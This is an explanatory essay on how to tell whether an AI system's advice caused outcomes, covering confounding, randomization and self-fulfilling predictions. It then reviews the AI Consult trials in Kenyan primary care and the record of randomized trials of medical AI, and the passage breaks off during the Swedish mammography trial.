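# Attributing outcomes to an AI system's decisions when the alternative is never observed

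## Why an outcome alone does not show what a decision caused

Causal attribution means establishing what a decision caused, as opposed to what merely happened after it. The problem has long existed in medicine, law and economics. It now also arises with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which recommend treatments, bail terms and investments to people who may or may not act on the recommendation, and who want to know afterwards whether acting on it was a good idea.

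Suppose an AI system recommends a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor follows the recommendation, and the patient recovers. The recovery alone doesn't show that the advice helped. Under the treatment the doctor had in mind, the patient might have died, recovered just as well, or recovered sooner. Nobody can tell which from the patient's chart, because these possibilities differ only in what would have happened under a treatment the patient never received.

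### Potential outcomes

Statisticians represent this by giving each patient two potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if the patient dies within some fixed period and 0 if the patient survives. Y(1) is the value Y would take under the treatment the AI recommends, and Y(0) is its value under whatever the doctor would have done otherwise. The outcome that does not occur is the counterfactual. The effect of the recommended treatment on this patient is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both values for the same patient, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

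Holland saw two ways around this problem. One is to assume that nothing would have changed without the action. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure of having caused it, because they assume the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark. That assumption is usually safe for lamps but much less safe for people, as an example in Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows. A man with a headache takes an aspirin and the headache goes away. He seems to have seen both outcomes, with and without the pill, but he saw them at different times, and headaches often go away by themselves. For this purpose, the man before the pill and the man after it are two different units, each with one missing outcome. The same objection applies with more force to sepsis patients, because their condition changes by the hour.

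The other way is to ask about the average effect over a population instead of the effect on a single patient. This average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means "the average of". It equals E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so different patients can supply the two averages. Patients who get the treatment provide information about Y(1), and patients who go without it provide information about Y(0).

An average effect can hide differences between individuals. Hernán and Robins, in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), imagine twenty members of Zeus's family who might each receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all received one and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant would kill six of them and save another six.

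The notation also assumes that Y(1) is well defined, which may not hold for AI advice. If a system allocates intensive-care beds, giving a bed to one patient denies it to another, so a patient's outcome no longer depends only on that patient's own treatment. "Following the advice" may mean giving the exact recommended dose or one close to it, and the advice may come from this month's version of the model or last month's. A question about what advice caused also has no answer unless it specifies the alternative and the length of follow-up. The length matters because an effect can change over time. Hernán and Robins describe a plague antibiotic that reduces deaths by 95% over one year but not over a hundred years.

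### Confounding

Comparing different patients can show a treatment's effect only if the patients are alike in the ways that affect the outcome, and outside experiments they seldom are. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, give the standard example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for the patients who seem sicker. Those patients will do worse even if the treatments are equally good. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when something, here how sick the patient is, influences both the decision and the outcome, so that its effect gets mixed up with the effect of the decision.

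It can make the answer wrong, not just imprecise. Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half of whom received a treatment, and the deaths were as follows.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 240 of 800 died (30%) | 80 of 200 died (40%) |
| Mild cases | 10 of 200 died (5%) | 80 of 800 died (10%) |
| All cases | 250 of 1,000 died (25%) | 160 of 1,000 died (16%) |

Treated patients had a lower death rate than untreated patients among both severe and mild cases. The bottom row shows the reverse, with a quarter of the treated patients dying against 16% of the rest, because doctors gave the treatment mostly to people who were already likely to die. Severe cases made up 80% of the treated patients but only 20% of the untreated. An administrator who looked only at the bottom row would withdraw the treatment.

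If severity was recorded, we can correct the comparison by estimating the death rate if everyone had been treated and the death rate if no one had. Of the 2,000 patients, half were severe cases and half were mild. If everyone had been treated, the death rate would be half of 30% plus half of 5%, or 17.5%. If no one had been treated, it would be half of 40% plus half of 10%, or 25%. So the treatment prevents 75 deaths per thousand patients, although the raw comparison made it look as though it caused 90.

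Reversals of this kind occur in real records. Ding works through a 1986 comparison of two procedures for kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a small puncture in 83%. Yet open surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). Doctors had used open surgery on 77% of the large stones but only 24% of the small ones, so the puncture was used mostly on easier cases.

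Adjustment can account only for factors that were recorded. If the hospital's files left out severity, they would show only 250 deaths in one group of 1,000 patients and 160 in the other. Those totals fit the explanation above, but they would fit equally well if all the patients were alike and the treatment killed 90 in every 1,000. No calculation on those files could show which explanation is right, even with more files of the same kind.

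Adjusting for a rough record of severity may not be enough either. Suppose the clerks misclassify one patient in five, recording severe cases as mild and mild ones as severe. Adjusting for what they wrote gives a death rate of about 23% with treatment and 18% without, so a beneficial treatment still looks harmful. Anyone who adjusts for hospital records therefore assumes that the records accurately include whatever led the doctor to act. Some of what influences doctors, such as a patient's colour, a remark from the family or a bad feeling, is never recorded.

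### Why randomization works

If a coin flip decides who is treated instead, each group gets about 500 of the 1,000 severe patients and about 500 of the 1,000 mild ones. Roughly 150 severe and 25 mild patients die in the treated group (17.5%), compared with roughly 200 and 50 in the untreated group (25%). Comparing the two death rates directly now gives the answer that previously required adjusting for severity, and it would do so even if nobody had recorded severity or thought of it.

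Assigning patients by coin flip creates a property that Hernán and Robins call exchangeability. If the research assistants had misread their instructions and treated the wrong group, we would expect the same results, because the coin flip did not depend on signs of illness such as a patient's colour, and so neither group was expected to be sicker at the start. Chance can still put more of the sick patients in one group, but this imbalance tends to shrink as the trial grows. Statisticians can also calculate how much of it to expect, which they cannot do for the bias from a confounder that nobody recorded.

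Ding simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their health score by about half a point on average, though it helps some of them. A "perfect doctor", who knows each patient's individual effect, treats only those the treatment will not harm. The treated patients then score 2.17 points higher than the untreated, and a naive reader would conclude that the treatment greatly helps everyone. A "clueless doctor", who flips a coin, gets a difference of −0.55, which is close to the true average effect. An AI system that was very good at identifying who would benefit would be in the perfect doctor's position. The better it chose, the less we could learn about the treatment from a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients.

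### Three different questions

"Did the AI's advice work?" can mean at least three things, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

The question can be about the average effect of the advice. Answering it requires comparing outcomes when doctors see the advice with outcomes when they don't, which a randomized trial with enough patients can do.

It can also mean asking how good the whole policy is. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and its value is the average outcome if people always follow it. This is easy to confuse with the effect of the treatments the rule assigns. In Ding's simulated population, treating nobody gives an average score of 0 and treating everybody gives −0.5, so the treatment does harm on average. The perfect doctor's rule, which treats about three patients in ten, scores about +0.2, better than either. A trial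 that compared "treat all" with "treat none" would find harm but would not reveal that a good rule for using the treatment exists. When a rule has not yet been used, researchers sometimes try to estimate its value from records made under a different one, a method called off-policy evaluation.

Finally, it can mean "Did this decision cause this outcome?" Dawid and Musio separate questions about the effects of causes, which trials address, from questions about the causes of effects, which they argue are fundamentally harder. Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. Even if no event is missing from one woman's history, and everyone agrees that she took the drug and developed diabetes, it remains uncertain whether the drug caused her diabetes.

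A doctor whose patient recovered faces the same difficulty. Suppose a flawless trial has shown that 17.5% of patients die on the recommended treatment and 25% on the alternative, and this patient is typical of those in the trial. Of every thousand people treated, 825 survive. If the treatment never harms anyone, 75 of them survive because of it. But the treatment might also kill some people who would otherwise have lived, as the transplants did in Zeus's family, and then it must save more than 75 to produce the same totals. At the extreme, it saves 250 and kills 175. So the chance that this patient recovered because of the treatment is between 9% and 30%, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow the range. Knowing more about the patient, or about how the treatment works, would sometimes narrow it. When the outcome is a harm, the corresponding quantity is called the probability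 of necessity, which matters in court.

On these numbers, even with ideal evidence behind the treatment, the patient would more likely than not have recovered without it.

Finding out what caused a past event can be useful even to someone who cares only about the future. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) makes this point about the claim that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. The claim is about the past, and randomized trials do not directly test it, but knowing whether it is true would still give indirect evidence about which policies might help.

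### People choose when to follow advice

In most textbook cases, the treatment is a pill. Unlike a pill, advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, and people choose which advice to follow. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that accurate recommendations may fail to improve decisions if people selectively ignore them.

This brings confounding back by another door. It is tempting to compare the cases in which doctors followed the AI with the cases in which they overrode it. But a doctor who goes along with the system on routine patients and overrides it on alarming ones will have better results when following it, even if the advice is worthless. The obvious remedy is to randomize whether the doctor sees the advice at all, which is the design that Ben-Michael and colleagues propose. It measures the effect of showing the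 advice, ignored advice included. If the advice would lower deaths by five percentage points wherever doctors took it up, and they took it up in two cases out of five, the trial would find a difference of two points. (In bail decisions there is the further trouble of selective labels, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.)

People can also follow advice only in part. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment on pension portfolios in which every participant received AI advice but the recommendations differed. Between 28 and 40% of the difference between recommendations appeared in participants' final portfolios. The advice changed the amount and kind of risk they took but did not detectably improve their returns for that risk.

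Advice can also affect decisions in ways that have little to do with its content. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States difficult written cases for which five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. The AI's advice was poor. Physicians who always followed its single recommended treatment would have chosen optimally 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians with no help. But physicians who saw that recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time. When the advice was bad, they tended to settle on a treatment next to the recommended one, and a few wrote that the system had made them think harder about the patient. The experiment shows that grading a system's recommendations, however carefully, is a poor guide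 to what will happen when people receive them, though the gain over unaided physicians could be chance (p = 0.077) and is not enough to conclude that bad advice helps.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some systems only make predictions and leave the recommendations to others. These are easier to judge when the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, as with weather forecasts, because one can wait and see whether it comes true. A forecast doesn't change whether it rains, so if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, that is evidence of skill.

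*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts weather forecasts with hospital predictions, which are made in order to change what happens. Its example is a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in sepsis patients within the next six hours. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the model gives a hundred patients a 60% risk, clinicians respond with fluids and steroids, and only twenty patients develop the problem. The model appears to have overstated the risk threefold. But the log of predictions and outcomes would be identical whether the model was exactly right and treatment spared forty patients, or eighty of the hundred were never going to develop the problem and treatment prevented nothing. Balcarcel and colleagues note that the models whose warnings lead to the most successful treatment may look the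 least accurate once in use, and that hospitals may drop them as a result.

A harmful decision can also make the model behind it look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, and its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, so the model is accurate. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die even sooner, and the model now does better than before at separating patients who die early from those who live longer.

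A change in accuracy after deployment therefore indicates benefit or harm only if we also know whom the hospital treated before and how it uses the predictions now. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk have the event. For the simple setting they study, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments has been useless for those choices. If acting on its predictions had changed any patient's risk, the percentages it assigned would no longer match how often the event occurs.

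A forecast's subject matter is a poor guide to whether the forecast can be scored directly against the outcome. A forecast of a hurricane's path can be scored this way, but a forecast of how many people the hurricane will kill cannot, because people who hear it can leave.

One remedy is a hold-out group, some part of the population that the model's output never reaches. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter their own outcomes, lists this among the ways to get unbiased data once a system is in use. If the group is chosen at random, this is a form of randomization. But it also means knowing that a model has flagged someone and doing nothing. Some of the engineering teams in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) knew that if they acted on a warning, they couldn't tell whether it had been correct, but regulation and business risk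 kept them from holding back. Such teams have plenty of logs, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against treating monitoring data as though it came from a designed comparison. For example, a system with more users will produce more incidents, whatever its quality.

### Advice that experts cannot check

When outcomes are hard to interpret, a good doctor can instead judge the advice directly by reading the recommendation and the reasons for it. This is how people judge most advice, whether it comes from a person or a machine, and it is sensible. An expert can spot a wrong dose in a minute, without waiting for deaths to accumulate.

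Judging advice by expert ratings depends on the expert knowing at least as well as the adviser. Sivaraman and colleagues scored treatments by the consensus of their five specialists. If a system had proposed a better treatment than any of the five would have thought of, the panel would probably have marked it down, and a physician who moved it back towards ordinary practice would have appeared to improve it. There is no particular reason to think this happened, since patient records also suggested that this system lost its advantage over doctors in several kinds of complex case. But the scores alone could not have revealed it, because they measured each treatment against the panel's own judgement.

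Even the best human experts cannot reliably check a superhuman recommendation by reading it, because it is better than the advice they would give. Some superhuman work can still be verified easily. For example, a computer can check each step of a formal proof that no person could have discovered. There is no comparable check for a treatment plan for a patient with four failing organs. Experts can usefully catch a false premise, such as an allergy the system overlooked, but brilliant advice and plausible nonsense may look much the same to someone who can follow neither. The remaining evidence is what happens to people who take the advice compared with those who do not.

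So judgment shifts towards outcomes where the alternative to judging by outcomes has stopped working, but measuring differences in outcomes can take many patients. To detect the fall in deaths from 25% to 17.5% in the example above, a trial needs roughly 460 patients in each group, using the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of finding a real effect. Suppose the best specialists already achieve 17.5% and a superhuman system would achieve 16.5%. That difference would save ten lives in every thousand patients, but a trial would need roughly 22,000 patients in each group to detect it.

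## An AI safety check for clinicians in Kenya, studied twice

Researchers have evaluated a medical tool called AI Consult by asking doctors to grade the care that clinicians gave with it and by tracking what happened to the patients. The grades clearly improved. Patient outcomes may have improved slightly or not at all, and it is hard to tell which, partly because the main trial's raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions.

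Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, developed AI Consult for its clinical officers. These clinicians have three years of training plus an internship, and they diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present. During a visit, the officer types notes into an electronic record. Each time the officer finishes a field, such as the history, the tests ordered or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far and a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model much weaker than today's best. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow puts a bell on the screen, which the officer can open or ignore. Red, which can be triggered by missing vital signs, for instance, opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer then decides whether to change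 the plan.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool between January and April 2025. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it.

Penda assigned clinicians at random, though the researchers describe the work as a quality improvement study. Within each of 15 clinics, some clinicians were given access to AI Consult and the rest worked without it, for totals of 57 and 49. The tool also ran silently for the 49 without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

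A panel of 108 physicians then graded the written records of a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month induction period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common in the AI group (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7 to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits in the AI group and about 35% in the other group, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

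Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four (p = 0.234). About 60% of patients never answered, so Korom and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

The physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about one patient in 25 still felt unwell a week later. If the patients who answered the phone were typical, more than nine in ten of those whose treatment the physicians marked as wrong felt better anyway. Many illnesses in primary care go away whatever the clinician does. A rating of how someone made a decision is called a process measure. Here, even a large improvement in the process measure could improve how patients felt only slightly, because so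 few still felt unwell.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, focused mainly on patient outcomes. Their trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, ran from April to July 2025 in all 16 clinics. A statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the record system with AI Consult and 51 to use it without. Each patient belonged to the same arm as the officer who saw them. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis covered 9,347.

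The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants who did not know which arm patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14, and lost touch with only 90. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event, also without knowing the patient's arm.

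Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison arm (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. For an outcome this rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks, so 0.77 corresponds to roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool. The interval includes 1, the value for no effect.

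The panel's ratings were much more favourable. Among 2,000 visits whose notes the physicians graded, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher in the AI arm for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

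### Why the raw rates and the adjusted estimate disagree

The raw failure rate is slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted estimate favours it. This reversal is probably due to where the patients came from.

Agweyu and colleagues used cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups to one arm of a trial. Here a cluster is all the patients of one clinical officer. They chose this design because an officer who had the tool for only some visits would carry what the alerts had taught into visits without it. The 2025 study provides evidence of such learning. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among the others.

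Randomizing 103 officers rather than 9,691 patients makes the groups more likely to differ by chance. Patients of the same officer also resemble each other, since they often come from the same neighbourhood and the same person treats them all, so each additional patient adds less information than a patient of a new officer would. Statisticians usually express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients in the same cluster. The trial's planners assumed about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which requires a correlation of only about 0.006. Under these assumptions, 9,000 patients would provide as much information as 6,000 randomized individually.

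Clusters can also be spread unevenly across clinics. The statistician assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which kept the two arms almost equal in size overall. But the published methods don't mention balancing the arms within each clinic, which Penda had done before, and at some clinics the split was very lopsided.

| Clinic | Patients without AI Consult | Patients with AI Consult |
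|---|---|---|
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| All 16 clinics | 4,654 | 4,693 |

Zimmerman supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm but only 9% of those in the comparison arm. If patients at Zimmerman and Kawangware were more likely than others to have a treatment failure, whatever tool the officer used, the AI arm would look worse for reasons unrelated to the AI.

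An imbalance like this can make a tool that helps at every clinic look harmful overall, just as the kidney stone records made open surgery look like the worse procedure. Doctors' choices caused the imbalance in those records, while this one arose by chance.

The adjusted estimate mostly compares patients within the same clinic, which removes much of this distortion. It also accounts for differences between individual officers, so one busy officer with many failures has less influence than in the raw totals. Agweyu and colleagues report both results without explaining why they differ, so the explanation based on clinic mix is inferred from the patient counts. Their clinic-by-clinic estimates support it, since 14 of the 16 favour the tool. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker evidence than 14 separate studies would be.

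The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, and it was the trial's primary analysis. Also adjusting for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the officer's experience moved the odds ratio only a little further, to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). The result is still tentative, because its direction changes when the analysts account for clinics. It depends on the model adjusting properly for clinics such as Kawangware, where only 24 patients received care without the tool.

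### Explaining better ratings without clearly better outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe, that it did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days, and that any benefit is probably modest. They also regard the better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans as strong evidence of better care. In a University of Birmingham press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, senior author Bilal Mateen called the findings "reassuring but also sobering". Co-author Alastair Denniston said that because many primary care conditions clear up on their own, even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure easily.

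Outside experts commented on the study in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Jonathan Chen of Stanford University called the study important because it went beyond simulated tests. He said he was most excited about AI giving more people access to care, which the trial did not examine. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, warned that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight.

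Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is that the tool led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the tool does nothing for patients, but the range also includes benefits well worth the four US cents per patient that the model cost to run.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its planners chose a sample size to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The ratings in the 2025 study showed 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevents were as dangerous as the rest, that would mean 13% fewer failures, or about 2.5 fewer per 1,000 patients. The true figure would be lower, since some patients get worse despite faultless care. To get anywhere near a halving, the tool would have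 to prevent mainly the most dangerous errors. Red alerts are meant to do that, so a larger effect is possible, but it isn't surprising that the trial missed statistical significance. Mateen told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Ignored advice probably accounts for some of the gap, since officers fully followed only about one red alert in five. Korom and colleagues have evidence that following the alerts matters. In the first month of their study, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians who could not see them. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, compared with 40% among those without it. The estimated reduction in treatment errors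 was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The 2026 trial had no added incentives to follow the advice.

The trial set out to measure the effect of giving ordinary clinicians the tool, and clinicians who ignore some of its alerts are part of that effect. Following more of the advice is also not always better. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits with an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of visits. But of the 115 responses that contained potentially harmful advice, clinicians adopted that advice at least partly in 67.

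The comparison group may also have already learned from AI Consult. Penda's earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began in the same clinics on 22 April, so some officers in the comparison group had probably just used the tool for eleven weeks. If they retained any of what they had learned, the trial would understate the tool's effect on clinicians who have never used it.

Fourteen days may be too short to see a benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described to Michigan Public a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect. She believes that without the alert she would have sent him home. His cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, and the trial would then have recorded no failure.

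Long-term benefits of this sort should be preceded by more diagnosis and treatment, though, because clinicians have to diagnose a condition before treating it. The trial found no such increase for the chronic conditions it tracked. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with the tool and 5.5% without it, and started treatment in 17% of those newly diagnosed with the tool and 24% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. A longer follow-up might reveal benefits from rarer diagnoses like the boy's, but the tool seems unlikely to prevent many strokes through better control of blood pressure if it does not lead officers to diagnose or treat more people who have high blood pressure.

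The remaining possibility is that the raters were partly rewarding better notes. They saw only what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. History-taking improved most, with 32% fewer errors, but there it is especially hard to tell whether a clinician didn't ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. The 2026 panel rated treatment plans as better with the tool, but officers who had it were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with fever (42% of cases, against 46% without it).

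In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this possibility more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined a patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then graded both plans without being told which was the revision. For 59 of these patients, academic physicians also graded the plans from the written record.

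The academics found an error in 63% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced that rate by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same 59 patients found errors in 93% of the original plans and a reduction of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Across the whole study, these physicians found almost no difference. The health workers said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of visits.

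The academics were not necessarily misled by tidy notes. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that the academics, who had more training, may have better understood the long-term risks. The 59 patients were also not a random sample, and the health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers. Even so, the people with the most information about the patients saw the least improvement, which is a good reason to give less weight to ratings based only on notes.

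The most likely explanation is that AI Consult brings a small benefit, which the trial could not detect and which is smaller than the ratings suggest. It is almost as likely that AI Consult brings no benefit.

### When the adviser knows more than the raters

Despite their faults, ratings suit a tool like AI Consult fairly well. The tool mostly checks a clinical officer's work against guidelines that any family physician knows, so the raters are qualified to judge whether the officer missed something.

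The panel's ratings would be much less useful for a superhuman system, because this panel, like the sepsis specialists, would measure advice against its own judgement. A system that brought every officer exactly up to the panel's standard would get a perfect score, while one that exceeded it would lose marks wherever it disagreed with the panel. Low ratings could therefore mean that the advice was either worse or better than the panel's standard.

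Averaging the opinions of more raters would reduce the effect of their disagreements, but it would not supply knowledge that none of them have. In the 2025 study, pairs of physicians agreed only modestly about whether a visit contained an error, scoring 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, do the rating. On most measures, both models found larger benefits than the physicians did. By the models' counts, treatment errors fell by 22% and 19%, compared with 13% by the physicians' count. The models may have detected improvements that the physicians missed. But clinicians in the AI group had been revising their notes to satisfy a closely related model, and Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the models' ratings.

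A laboratory test avoids this difficulty because its result does not depend on a rater's knowledge or the quality of the notes. Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone suspected those conditions. If a superhuman adviser had ordered tests that every physician considered pointless, and many had come back positive, the results would have shown it was right. In Kano, the model's comments led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive (about 4%). Broad screening of patients with symptoms found anaemia in about 11%, so the model was worse at choosing whom to test than a rule of testing everyone with symptoms would have been.

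Tests like these can check a diagnosis within a day or two, but no laboratory test can show whether a patient would have done better on a different treatment.

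## The record of randomized trials of AI in medicine

The AI Consult trial was unusual in making patients' health its main outcome. Researchers have run well over a hundred randomized trials of AI in medicine, and most measured an earlier step, such as how many polyps a doctor found or how long a scan took. The AI usually did well on those measures. Very few trials were designed to test whether AI reduced deaths or serious illness, so nobody yet knows how often it does.

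### What the trials measured

Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found 41 trials published by October 2021. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 up to November 2023. Later totals are hard to compare because reviewers differ over which trials qualify. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) includes only 54 trials published between 2017 and 2025, while *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) lists 73 trials of generative AI alone, half of them with 100 participants or fewer.

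Randomized trials are still a tiny part of the research on medical language models. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies published between January 2022 and September 2025, most of which used simulated cases or exam-style questions. Of the 1,048 that used data from real patients, 19 were prospective randomized trials.

In 70 of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed (81%), the AI succeeded on the main outcome. That outcome was a measure of diagnosis in just over half of the trials. Thirty-seven trials were in gastroenterology, all of software that analyses video during procedures such as colonoscopy, and four groups ran 24 of them. Finding more polyps should prevent some cancers, but a trial that counts polyps cannot show how many cancers are prevented.

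Plana and colleagues classed the outcome measures in 83% of the trials they reviewed as clinical, but they counted polyp detection as a clinical outcome. Reducing deaths is a stricter standard, and Eric Topol noted in *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024) that none of the 88 published trials he and his colleagues had reviewed had that as its main aim.

Recent reviews of single specialties show some change. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 cardiology trials by April 2026, of which 22 (71%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only three trials had death, a new stroke or similar event, or the return of a disease as their main outcome, and all three reported a benefit. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten trials with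 about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI and five tested other decision-support software. Eight of the ten trials reported an improvement in at least one process measure, and two reported fewer deaths.

Many of the trials were small, and many took place at a single site.

| Review | Search ended | Trials | Median participants | Trials at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plana and colleagues, all medicine | October 2021 | 41 | 294 | 51% |
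| Han and colleagues, all medicine | November 2023 | 86 | 359 | 63% |
| Ong and colleagues, cardiology | April 2026 | 31 | 455 | 42% |

Reporting is also incomplete. In 2020 an international group published CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting trials of AI that includes the version of the algorithm and an analysis of its errors. None of the 41 trials in the 2022 review met every item, though many of them began before the checklist existed. Timing is a weaker explanation for the later cardiology trials, where the typical trial reported 57% of the items and none reported them all.

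### Why so many trials succeeded

The success rate of 81% is high partly because some trials measured outcomes that AI was likely to improve. Software built to point out polyps will probably help doctors find more of them, and AI shortened the procedure or examination in all six cardiology trials that measured how long it took.

Doctors also usually knew when they had the AI, which can affect how hard they look and how they record what they see. This was one of the main reasons Ong and colleagues rated only seven of the 31 trials they reviewed as having a low risk of bias.

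Publication bias probably explains some of the rest. Researchers and companies have less reason to publish a trial that found nothing, and Han and colleagues consider such bias likely. Nobody knows what proportion of trials goes unpublished, but if every favourable trial were published and only one in three of the others, a published success rate of 81% would correspond to about 59% among all trials conducted.

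### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) shows how much depends on which outcome researchers choose. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

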